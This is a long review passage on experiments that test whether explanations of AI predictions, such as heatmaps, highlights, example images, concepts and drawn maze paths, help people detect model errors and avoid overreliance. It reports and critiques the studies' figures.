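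Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, gave people many more mistakes to find. They deliberately picked comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that the model often misclassified, so its accuracy was only 37.5%. First, 108 people rated the comments for toxicity. Another 480 people then guessed what share of the raters had called each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. The explanations highlighted the passages that the model classified as toxic.

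| What people saw with the comment | Right | Guessed too low | Guessed too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

The model's prediction made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Adding highlights changed neither their accuracy nor how often they agreed with the model. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a 5-point change in accuracy.

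Highlights did affect the kind of mistake people made. When people saw no prediction, highlights led them to underestimate toxicity more often (35.3% of the time instead of 27.6%). When they saw a prediction, the increase was too small to be significant. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted text and paid less attention to the rest. This is a weakness of highlighting whenever the model's error is an omission, because a model that misses an insult doesn't highlight it.

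People seem to have used the highlights mainly as a reading aid. Highlights from a simpler model, which looked only at individual words, worked about as well, even though they did not show how the main model reached its prediction. Highlights also saved the extra time people otherwise spent comparing the prediction with their own opinion. That is useful if speed matters, but it may also mean that people examined their disagreements with the model less carefully.

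Explanations may work better when they add information about the post. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) gave people short statements of the social bias that a post implied. On hard-to-recognise toxic posts, expert-written statements improved performance by 7.2%, compared with 2.4% for machine-written ones.

### Recognising that a model is faulty

Although the apartment formula made participants worse at correcting the price, it helped the researchers find the model's weakness. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they designed the strange apartments after seeing that the formula overvalued extra bathrooms. They were experts looking for a way to make the model fail, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

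Ribeiro and colleagues used their husky-and-wolf classifier to test whether people could recognise a faulty model. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed its predictions on ten new photographs to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the model misclassified a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing LIME explanations for the same photographs.

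| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the experiment had no control group that saw the photographs again without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, or taken the repeated questions as a hint that something was wrong. The two mistakes also made the problem unusually easy to spot, because they were the only photographs in which the snow and the animal suggested different answers. Twelve students had worked out the problem without any explanation. A later husky-and-wolf experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) had control conditions, but it measured how well people predicted the model's answers, not whether they rejected the model.

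Ribeiro and colleagues also tested crowd workers on two models that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. One relied on irrelevant clues such as authors' names and message headers. It scored 94.0% on posts from the original collection but only 57.3% on websites about religion. The other model, trained on data from which the researchers had removed many of these clues, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. Most workers who compared the two models' explanations picked the one that did better on the websites. Someone going by the scores on the original posts would have rejected it.

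In another experiment, workers marked words for the faulty model to ignore, and retraining it without those words made it more accurate on the websites. The workers didn't need to know anything about machine learning, because it is fairly obvious that an email header has nothing to do with religion. Comparing two models is also easier than judging one, since a person only has to decide which set of reasons looks worse.

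Professional data scientists did worse on subtler problems. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 of them a model that predicted whether someone had a high income, along with a tool for explaining it. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so each contribution can be drawn as a curve. The researchers built six problems into the exercise and asked a question about each.

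| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Many high earners had the average age, 38, filled in as their age | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features gave the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| The ranges for weekly working hours were arbitrary | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 might not suit present-day predictions | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

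On average, participants noticed fewer than half of the problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the artificial jump in predicted income at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half of the participants, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others, but they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable and considered the model about as ready to use. Only 18.3% of all participants rated its readiness low. People who had used machine learning for longer, or who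 read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy it.

Many people did not understand the charts they were using. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score shown in explanations of single predictions, and even fewer could accurately describe what the other charts showed. The results show that people misused these tools, but neither study had a group without a tool, so we can't tell whether people would have found more problems without one.

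### When nobody knows what the flaw is

A faulty model can be hard to recognise because its predictions are often right. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold models for identifying dog breeds. They saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. These are the median ratings for three of the models with each kind of heatmap:

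| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Gradient heatmaps show the slope for each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages the slopes over several noisy copies of the photograph. People firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but mostly because they could see its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on the background. Most said its heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it.

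Separate tests on a model that told birds from dogs confirmed that heatmaps can show this kind of fault. The researchers had put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo, and the heatmaps emphasised the background. People can therefore notice evidence of a fault in an explanation without being sure that it justifies rejecting the model. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may have relied on the predictions because dog breeds are easy to check, and might behave differently on a less familiar task.

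In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared people who knew what kind of flaw to look for with people who did not, by telling a random subset of their 200 participants about possible spurious signals. They also included a group that saw only predictions. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before.

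The researchers tested SmoothGrad, influence functions, and TCAV. Influence functions list the training cases that most affected a prediction. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with examples. The table shows median ratings of how likely people were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
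|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been told about possible flaws, explanations lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference. But a 3 is neutral, and someone who is undecided may not stop a company from using the model. The only group that clearly leaned towards rejecting it had TCAV explanations and knew what to look for.

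Another part of the study, which used X-rays of hands, shows more clearly why it matters to know which flaw to look for. The researchers added a hospital's tag to every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate the stage of bone development. The model learned to rely on the tag. Someone who suspects this can ask for an explanation of the "pre-puberty" prediction on a tagged X-ray and see whether the heatmap highlights the tag. Without that suspicion, they might check only untagged X-rays, where the heatmap has no tag to highlight. With TCAV, a person has to think of the tag before they can test whether the model uses it.

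Some flaws are hard to see even for someone looking for them. When the researchers blurred the background instead of adding a tag, heatmaps did not reliably show that the model depended on the blur. A heatmap shows which parts of an image matter to the model, but not what about those parts matters.

People who know what to look for can also raise false alarms. On hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues compared real heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Heatmaps from models that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, but those from models that did not rely on it still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A person who already suspected the tag could easily see it highlighted in a sound model's heatmap and reject the model.

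A more direct test is to change the suspected feature and see whether the model's prediction changes. To confirm which models were faulty, the researchers added the tag to images that a model had put in other classes, then counted how often its prediction changed to "pre-puberty". They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if every spurious signal they tested changed its predictions to any given class less than 10% of the time.

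*UNMASK* (2026) has a similar check for text that requires neither editing the text nor interpreting an explanation. It takes cases where the suspected feature is present but the correct label is not the one associated with it, and compares the model's predictions on them with its predictions on cases without the feature. For example, if the film review model labels as positive 60 of 100 negative reviews that mention Hitchcock, but only 10 of 100 negative reviews that don't, that is strong evidence of the flaw.

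The harder problem is therefore thinking of the right feature to test. Explanations could help by suggesting candidate features, and researchers are trying to automate this. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) searches for concepts inside a trained image model without labels that identify the bias. On two standard datasets, suppressing concepts found this way substantially improved accuracy for the group on which the model did worst.

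Software can also look for unusual patterns in a model's explanations, but *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) warns that an unusual pattern may be a valid medical reason that rarely applies. So an expert often still has to decide whether the pattern reflects a rare symptom or a shortcut.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some existing explanation methods may be effective at revealing unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to score how well a method can do this. But a good score would not by itself show that people can find the flaw. In the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, heatmaps helped a neural network predict a model's failures but did not significantly help people.

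### Finding where a weakened model fails

A model can also be unreliable only for certain kinds of input, and a user who knew which ones could be more careful with them. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot would help people identify those inputs. The 42 participants, whose jobs involved making decisions, predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the season and the time of day.

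The researchers deliberately weakened the model by training it on only part of the data, which raised its average error from about 80 bicycles to about 130. The model also learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. All participants saw its predictions and a curve showing each feature's contribution. One group could ask a chatbot about the model and its explanations, while the other had a fixed list of questions and answers.

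Participants knew that the model was imperfect. They practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the correct answer after each one. They then made predictions for new cases without feedback or help. Finally, they answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight that asked them to pick the range of a feature, such as wind speed, where the model was most wrong. The researchers defined these ranges by comparing the weakened model with one trained on all the data.

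| | Chatbot | Fixed questions and answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak spots identified | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Average error in bicycles | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger experiment would change this, but with 42 people the margin of error for identifying weak spots is about 10 percentage points either way, so the chatbot could still have a useful advantage or a disadvantage. Participants also made only modest use of the help they had.

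Both groups found more of the model's weak spots than they would have by guessing, but they missed most of them. Assuming people guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they recognised only about one in five. Their predictions were still clearly better than the model's, so they could correct many of its errors without being able to identify its weak spots. For example, someone who knows that few people cycle in a gale can lower an implausibly high prediction without studying the model's curve for wind speed.

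That kind of common sense, or the feedback during practice, could also explain some of the correct answers about weak spots. Both groups saw the curves, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed. The researchers plan a larger study that includes people who see only the model's predictions.

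## Heatmaps and example images in image recognition

People who corrected the bicycle predictions could use what they knew about the weather. People can often judge whether a photograph's label is right just by looking, so an explanation helps only if it lets them see something they would otherwise miss.

Many image experiments use Grad-CAM heatmaps, which are computed from the last network layer that retains information about position. In a common type of network, this layer divides a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell holds a value for each of the many features the network has learned to detect. Grad-CAM weights each feature by how much the label's score would change if the feature's values increased. It multiplies each cell's values by these weights, adds up the results within the cell and sets negative totals to zero. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph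 and overlays it as colour.

Adding the features' contributions into one total per cell loses information. A total of 6 for a cell over a bird's breast could come from a feature for bright feathers with a value of 3 and a weight of 2, or from a feature for a blue-and-orange pattern with a value of 2 and a weight of 3. The heatmap shows the same colour in both cases, although many species have bright feathers and few have that pattern. It therefore shows which parts of the image influenced the prediction, but not what the model detected there or whether that supports the label.

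### One wrong label, two explanations

In an example from *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), a classifier labels a photograph of a bee eater as a lorikeet, another colourful bird. The photograph is adversarial, meaning that the researchers made small changes to its pixels to make the model misclassify it.

When a model mistakes one bird species for another, a Grad-CAM heatmap may still highlight the bird. This is some evidence that the model did not rely on the background, but the heatmap would probably also highlight the bird if the label were right. It therefore gives someone who can't tell the two species apart no more reason to reject the label.

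The example-based explanation shows the three training images of lorikeets that are closest to the photograph, as measured by the network's features. Lorikeets have a blue-and-orange pattern that bee eaters lack, so a viewer can see that the label is wrong without knowing what the bird is. The examples help by showing what a lorikeet looks like, even though the classifier doesn't compare photographs with training images when it assigns a label.

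### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested heatmaps and example images on 320 lay people, who each judged whether the labels on 30 images were correct. Half saw images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and the other half saw dogs of 120 breeds. Everyone saw the label, the model's confidence, a short definition of the label and three random training images of that class. Some groups also saw a heatmap or the three nearest training images.

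One of the heatmaps came from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a photograph without using the classifier. Another came from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the classifier's confidence in its label.

| Additional help | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
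| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people with the nearest images did significantly better than people with Grad-CAM or the heatmap that ignores the classifier. Since everyone had already seen random images of the class, the advantage came from seeing similar ones. On dog breeds, people with the nearest images or extremal perturbation were significantly less accurate than people with no additional help. The nearest images often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the real one, such as a mountain dog for a Gordon setter, and lay people could not tell them apart.

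These averages come from an unusually hard set of images. A third were adversarial and another third were ordinary photographs that the model had mislabelled, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on a normal mix of photographs with no adversarial images. For dogs in that mix, people shown the nearest images scored 82.9%, slightly better than the 81.1% for a simple rule that accepted any label with at least 50% confidence. People shown heatmaps did worse than the rule.

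On a normal mix of ImageNet photographs, heatmaps raised accuracy from 84.8% to as much as 88.8%. But one of the heatmaps that helped ignores the classifier, so the gain may not have come from learning how the classifier worked. How well a heatmap covered the labelled object also did not reliably predict whether people judged the label correctly.

A viewer who sees several similar photographs still has to work out which parts are similar. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers that mark the matching parts. They find the 50 training images most similar overall to the photograph being classified, re-rank them by their five best-matching pairs of patches, and choose the most common class among the top 20. The explanation shows up to five training images of the chosen class with the matching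 patches marked.

In one example, a classifier that uses only overall similarity labels a photo of an ibex "parachute" because the nearest training images also show clouds and blue sky. The patch-matching classifier compares mostly parts of the animal and labels the photo correctly. If it had matched patches of sky instead, a viewer could have seen that the evidence had nothing to do with parachutes.

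The researchers tested six kinds of help on 354 people who judged ImageNet labels and 355 who judged bird species. Half of the labels were wrong. People shown matched patches were better at rejecting wrong labels than people given any other kind of help. On both datasets, letting the AI decide when it was confident and leaving the other images to people was more accurate than relying on either the AI or people alone.

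But the researchers drew the test images separately for each classifier, so the groups did not all judge the same mistakes, and some may have been easier to spot. The complementary performance also depended on dividing the work, which does not require explanations.

### Explanations that make wrong labels look right

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell right predictions from wrong ones from the explanation alone. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each and hid the class names so participants could not rely on their own knowledge of birds or everyday objects.

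"HIVE: Evaluating the Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations" tested Grad-CAM and three models designed to be easier to interpret. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image, so its heatmap is part of the calculation. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with prototypes, which are patches from training images. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct.

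| Explanation | Images | Right predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

People judged most of the wrong predictions correct, whichever explanation they saw. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but participants may just have tended to answer "correct" when unsure. The studies had no group without explanations, because a prediction with no name and no explanation would give people nothing to judge. The gap between the last two columns is better evidence, and it is only 5 points for Grad-CAM on birds and 2 for BagNet on ImageNet. Even when the explanations differed, most people could not reliably use the difference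 to reject wrong predictions.

In a second task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, they were right 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. When asked which class the model had predicted, they identified its incorrect predictions 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps therefore gave people some idea of which class the model had predicted, but not of whether the prediction was correct.

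The models' similarity scores for the prototypes also matched people's ratings poorly. For ProtoTree, the correlation was just 0.06. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE was unfair to such models, partly because it split the prototypes by class and hid how strongly each one matched. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found them overwhelming (ProtoTree, for example, has 511 decision points).

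Participants still valued explanations. For a low-risk use, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was at least 6 points more accurate, on average. For a high-risk use, the average was 11 points.

### When the location is enough

Heatmaps can be very useful if the location they highlight reveals what the model is using. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) showed this with three pairs of classes: huskies and wolves, which the model told apart by the background; two families of leaves, which people could not easily distinguish by shape; and kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused.

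In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. While studying, some saw heatmaps, some saw none, and a control group saw maps of what tends to catch the eye, which were unrelated to the model. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests for some of the methods. Guessing would average 50%, and bold marks a significant improvement over no heatmap.

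| Heatmap while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | **84.8%** | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0%** | **85.0%** | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5%** | 82.6% | 53.7% |

When a model uses snow to tell huskies from wolves, a heatmap that highlights the snow reveals almost the whole rule. Heatmaps are less informative when the model relies on a particular property of the highlighted area. For example, highlighting a fox's ears doesn't show whether the model is using their size, shape or colour. Adebayo and colleagues encountered the same limit when their X-ray model relied on a blurred background.

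Colin and colleagues tested this account by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The heatmaps helped less when the regions looked more alike. The foxes had the most similar regions. But the experiment used only three pairs of classes, so something else about the foxes could explain the result. It also measured how well people predicted the model's output, not whether they could catch its mistakes.

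### Factory workers and radiologists

The strongest positive result for heatmaps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran two experiments with people who inspect images for a living.

In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked 200 photographs of circuit boards for defects such as missing or wrongly fitted components. They had about ten seconds per board. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. Twenty-six of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be.

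In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, making 5,650 assessments. They all saw a similar score, and 52 also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap.

Only 14% of the images in each experiment showed a defect or lesion, so the main measure was balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items that people catch and the share of sound items that they pass.

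| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| AI's right answers accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| AI's wrong answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, heatmaps helped workers accept the AI's right answers and overrule its wrong ones. The median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them. The average error in balanced accuracy fell by less, from 11.4% to 3.7%. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and 73% of the workers with heatmaps did better. Workers with heatmaps took about five seconds per board, no longer than those without.

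The researchers left out eight of the original 56 workers, six of them for running out of time, and five of those six had no heatmap. Including all eight hardly changes the result. A greater weakness is that the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards. Workers accepted its wrong answers 15 times out of 110 without heatmaps and 4 times out of 130 with them. The difference is statistically significant, but it could partly reflect something unusual about those five boards.

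Radiologists with heatmaps were also more accurate than those without. They found no more lesions, but they reported lesions in fewer of the healthy X-rays (about 23%, compared with 32%). However, they overruled fewer of the AI's wrong answers. That difference may be due to chance, since the AI was again wrong on only five images, but the medical experiment offers no evidence that heatmaps help experts catch the AI's errors.

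### Why the circuit-board heatmaps worked

Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with 288 crowd workers, who gained almost as much from heatmaps as the factory workers did (6.3 points of balanced accuracy, compared with 7.7). The share of wrong AI answers that the crowd workers overruled rose from 65.8% to 79.1%. Expertise made people better at the task, but they did not need it to benefit from the heatmap. The researchers suggest that experts benefit because they can compare an explanation with what they know about the subject. Most of the experiments that found little benefit used lay people, but the crowd workers' gains make it less likely that a lack of expertise explains those results.

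The task itself is a more likely explanation. A defect takes up a small part of a crowded circuit board, and much of the difficulty is finding it within a few seconds. A heatmap shortens that search. It would not help in this way with the bee eater, because everyone can already see where the bird is.

Workers could also compare the highlighted part with the same part of the faultless board. If the two matched, the AI had probably raised a false alarm. If a component was missing, they could see that for themselves. The heatmap thus helped them verify the AI's answer without needing to understand how the AI had reached it.

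The kind of heatmap probably mattered too. The AI had learned only from pictures of faultless boards, and its heatmaps marked places that looked different from those boards. A Grad-CAM heatmap for "lorikeet" instead marks whatever raised the score for that label, even if it is not unusual or wrong.

Lung lesions are also small and localised, but healthy chests vary so much that a radiologist can't reliably tell whether a shadow is a lesion by comparing it with a single reference picture. Judging the highlighted area is still difficult, and the highlighting may make a harmless shadow look more suspicious.

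X-ray heatmaps may also contain little information about errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, another American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. When the models reported a disease or other finding, they were wrong about half to two thirds of the time. The researchers measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and checked whether this helped identify the wrong findings.

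How much a heatmap concentrated on the chest added almost nothing to the model's own confidence as a way to identify wrong findings. In Hanoi, 57% of one model's reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered the error rate to 42%, while keeping only the half whose heatmaps concentrated most on the chest lowered it to 50%. At the hospital where the model was trained, selecting findings by heatmap slightly raised the error rate.

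No radiologists took part, and they might notice things that a single measure of concentration misses, such as heat on an old scar. But the result is a reason not to trust a finding just because the heatmap highlights a sensible place.

### Concepts that a person can correct

A model can show what it detected, as well as where, by naming the features it found. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-defined features, such as whether a patch of skin is scaly, and then bases its answer on those predictions. The user can change a predicted feature, which researchers call an intervention, and see whether the answer changes.

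In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested such models on 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology and on 104 lay people. The doctors and trainees distinguished melanoma from a harmless growth in ten photographs, with help from a model that was right on seven. All 12 could see and change the concepts, and some also had saliency maps. Those with the maps were right 81.7% of the time and those without them 75.0%, but with only 12 people the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). No one worked without the concepts, so the experiment can't show what the concepts contributed.

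These participants agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 66% of the images where they changed a concept and on 82% of the others. The researchers take this as a sign that changing concepts helped people avoid trusting the model too much. But people may have changed concepts mainly when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

The lay people played blackjack with a model that recognised the cards and suggested moves. Seeing the concepts, such as the total value of a hand, raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. The improvement across both models was statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided test). Changing the concepts made people agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

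In earlier tests, automatically replacing wrong concepts with right ones made such models more accurate, which suggested that interventions would help. When people changed the concepts, the concepts generally became more accurate, but the model's answers mostly did not. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models gave the concepts different weights than people did. If so, a dermatologist could correct a medically important feature with little effect on the model's diagnosis.

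## Explanations that let a person check the answer

Most of the explanations in these experiments show how a model reached its answer. But Fok and Weld argue that someone making a decision usually needs an easy way to check whether the answer is right, which they call verification.

An explanation can help a person check an answer even if it is not faithful, that is, even if it does not describe how the model reached the answer. People often guess the answer to a puzzle and only afterwards work out why it is right, and anyone can still use those reasons to check it.

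### How an explanation can make checking easier

Suppose an AI reports that a large maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Someone who sees only this answer has to trust it, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the path, they can trace it to check whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld compare this to graph colouring, a puzzle in which each point in a network must get one of three colours and no two connected points may share a colour. Finding a colouring can take a long search, but anyone can quickly check one by looking at each connection. Computer scientists call a solution that can be checked this way a certificate.

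People who can reliably tell when an AI is right can accept those answers and work out the rest themselves, so even a poor AI becomes useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of photographs correctly on their own and gets help from an AI that is right 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the two together would get 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% right.

A complete path proves that the maze has a solution, but if the AI's path runs through a wall, the maze may still have a solution that the AI missed.

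Whether a path helps also depends on the question. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, although people would still have to trust that no shorter paths exist.

Most feature attributions do not make checking easier. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, but a person has to read the whole review to find that out. By contrast, if a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights an encyclopaedia sentence that gives his birthplace, a person can check the answer by reading that sentence. Both explanations highlight text, so the type of explanation doesn't determine whether it helps with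 checking.

An attribution can still give a doctor reason to doubt a diagnosis, for example by highlighting something outside the lung in a scan for lung cancer. But the diagnosis may be right anyway, so the doctor has to examine the scan. Attributions can save more work when the hard part is knowing where to look, as with the circuit-board heatmaps that Senoner and colleagues tested.

### How well the argument fits past experiments

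If few explanations make checking easier, few should lead to complementary performance. Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments.

| | Complementary performance | Complementary performance, but also without explanations | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation enables verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation does not | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The fit is perfect, but Fok and Weld describe no procedure for deciding which explanations enable verification. If they knew the results of each experiment, that could have influenced their decisions. Some cases are hard to classify. In two of the experiments, people answered questions about long texts with the help of written arguments. Fok and Weld decided that a conversation with a language model enabled verification but a fixed argument did not, and only the conversation led to complementary performance.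 In a stronger test, people who don't know the results would judge whether each explanation enables verification.

The table also mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the task. At least 6 of the 24 results without verification come from tasks in which people predicted stock prices, loan repayments or what defendants would do. These outcomes depend partly on chance, so no explanation could have let people check the answers.

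### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues develop a similar idea into a model of how people weigh effort against benefits. A person can solve the task alone, check the AI's answer, or just accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort but is sometimes a mistake. The researchers propose that people choose whichever option seems most worthwhile, so overreliance is a choice that depends on the circumstances and not an unavoidable bias.

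A simple formula illustrates the choice. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability e, a right answer is worth v to the person, and checking takes effort worth c. If checking always leads to the right answer, it is worthwhile when

e·v > c.

If an AI is wrong 20% of the time and a person earns 50 cents for each right answer, checking the AI's answer is worth at most 10 cents of effort. If the person earns 1 cent for each right answer, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent. Checking also becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking is worth at most half a cent of effort, even when a right answer earns 50 cents.

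On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance if it lowers the effort of checking from above e·v to below it. It makes little difference when the task is easy to check without help, or when the explanation is as hard to follow as the task itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the experiment by Bansal and colleagues had both problems, because judging whether a review was positive was too easy and the explanations of the LSAT questions were too hard to follow.

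### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their model on 731 people, using mazes of 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). The main explanation was a coloured line from the start to the AI's suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

The first experiment compared this line with the AI's answer alone. The second compared it with written directions for the same path, such as "left, up, right". In the fourth, people solved hard mazes and earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other.

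The table shows how each change affected overreliance. The differences appear to be in log-odds, and negative numbers mean people accepted fewer wrong answers. Bold marks differences whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Comparison | Mazes | Change in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of easy ones, with the answer alone | – | **+3.97** | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Drawn path instead of the answer alone | Easy | −0.16 | −2.17 to 1.68 |
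| Drawn path instead of the answer alone | Medium | −0.92 | −2.08 to 0.31 |
| Drawn path instead of the answer alone | Hard | **−1.74** | −2.76 to −0.89 |
| Drawn path instead of written directions | Medium | **−1.63** | −2.78 to −0.56 |
| Drawn path instead of written directions | Hard | **−1.63** | −2.57 to −0.69 |
| 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Hard | **−0.93** | −1.46 to −0.41 |
| Drawn path instead of the answer alone, with payments | Hard | **−2.47** | −3.36 to −1.72 |

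A change of −1.74 divides the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 5.7. Someone who would otherwise accept half of the AI's wrong answers would accept about 15% of them.

The comparison with written directions is the best evidence that effort matters. The directions contained the same information as the drawn path, but people had to match each word to a square of the maze. At every level of difficulty, the written directions failed to reduce overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer alone.

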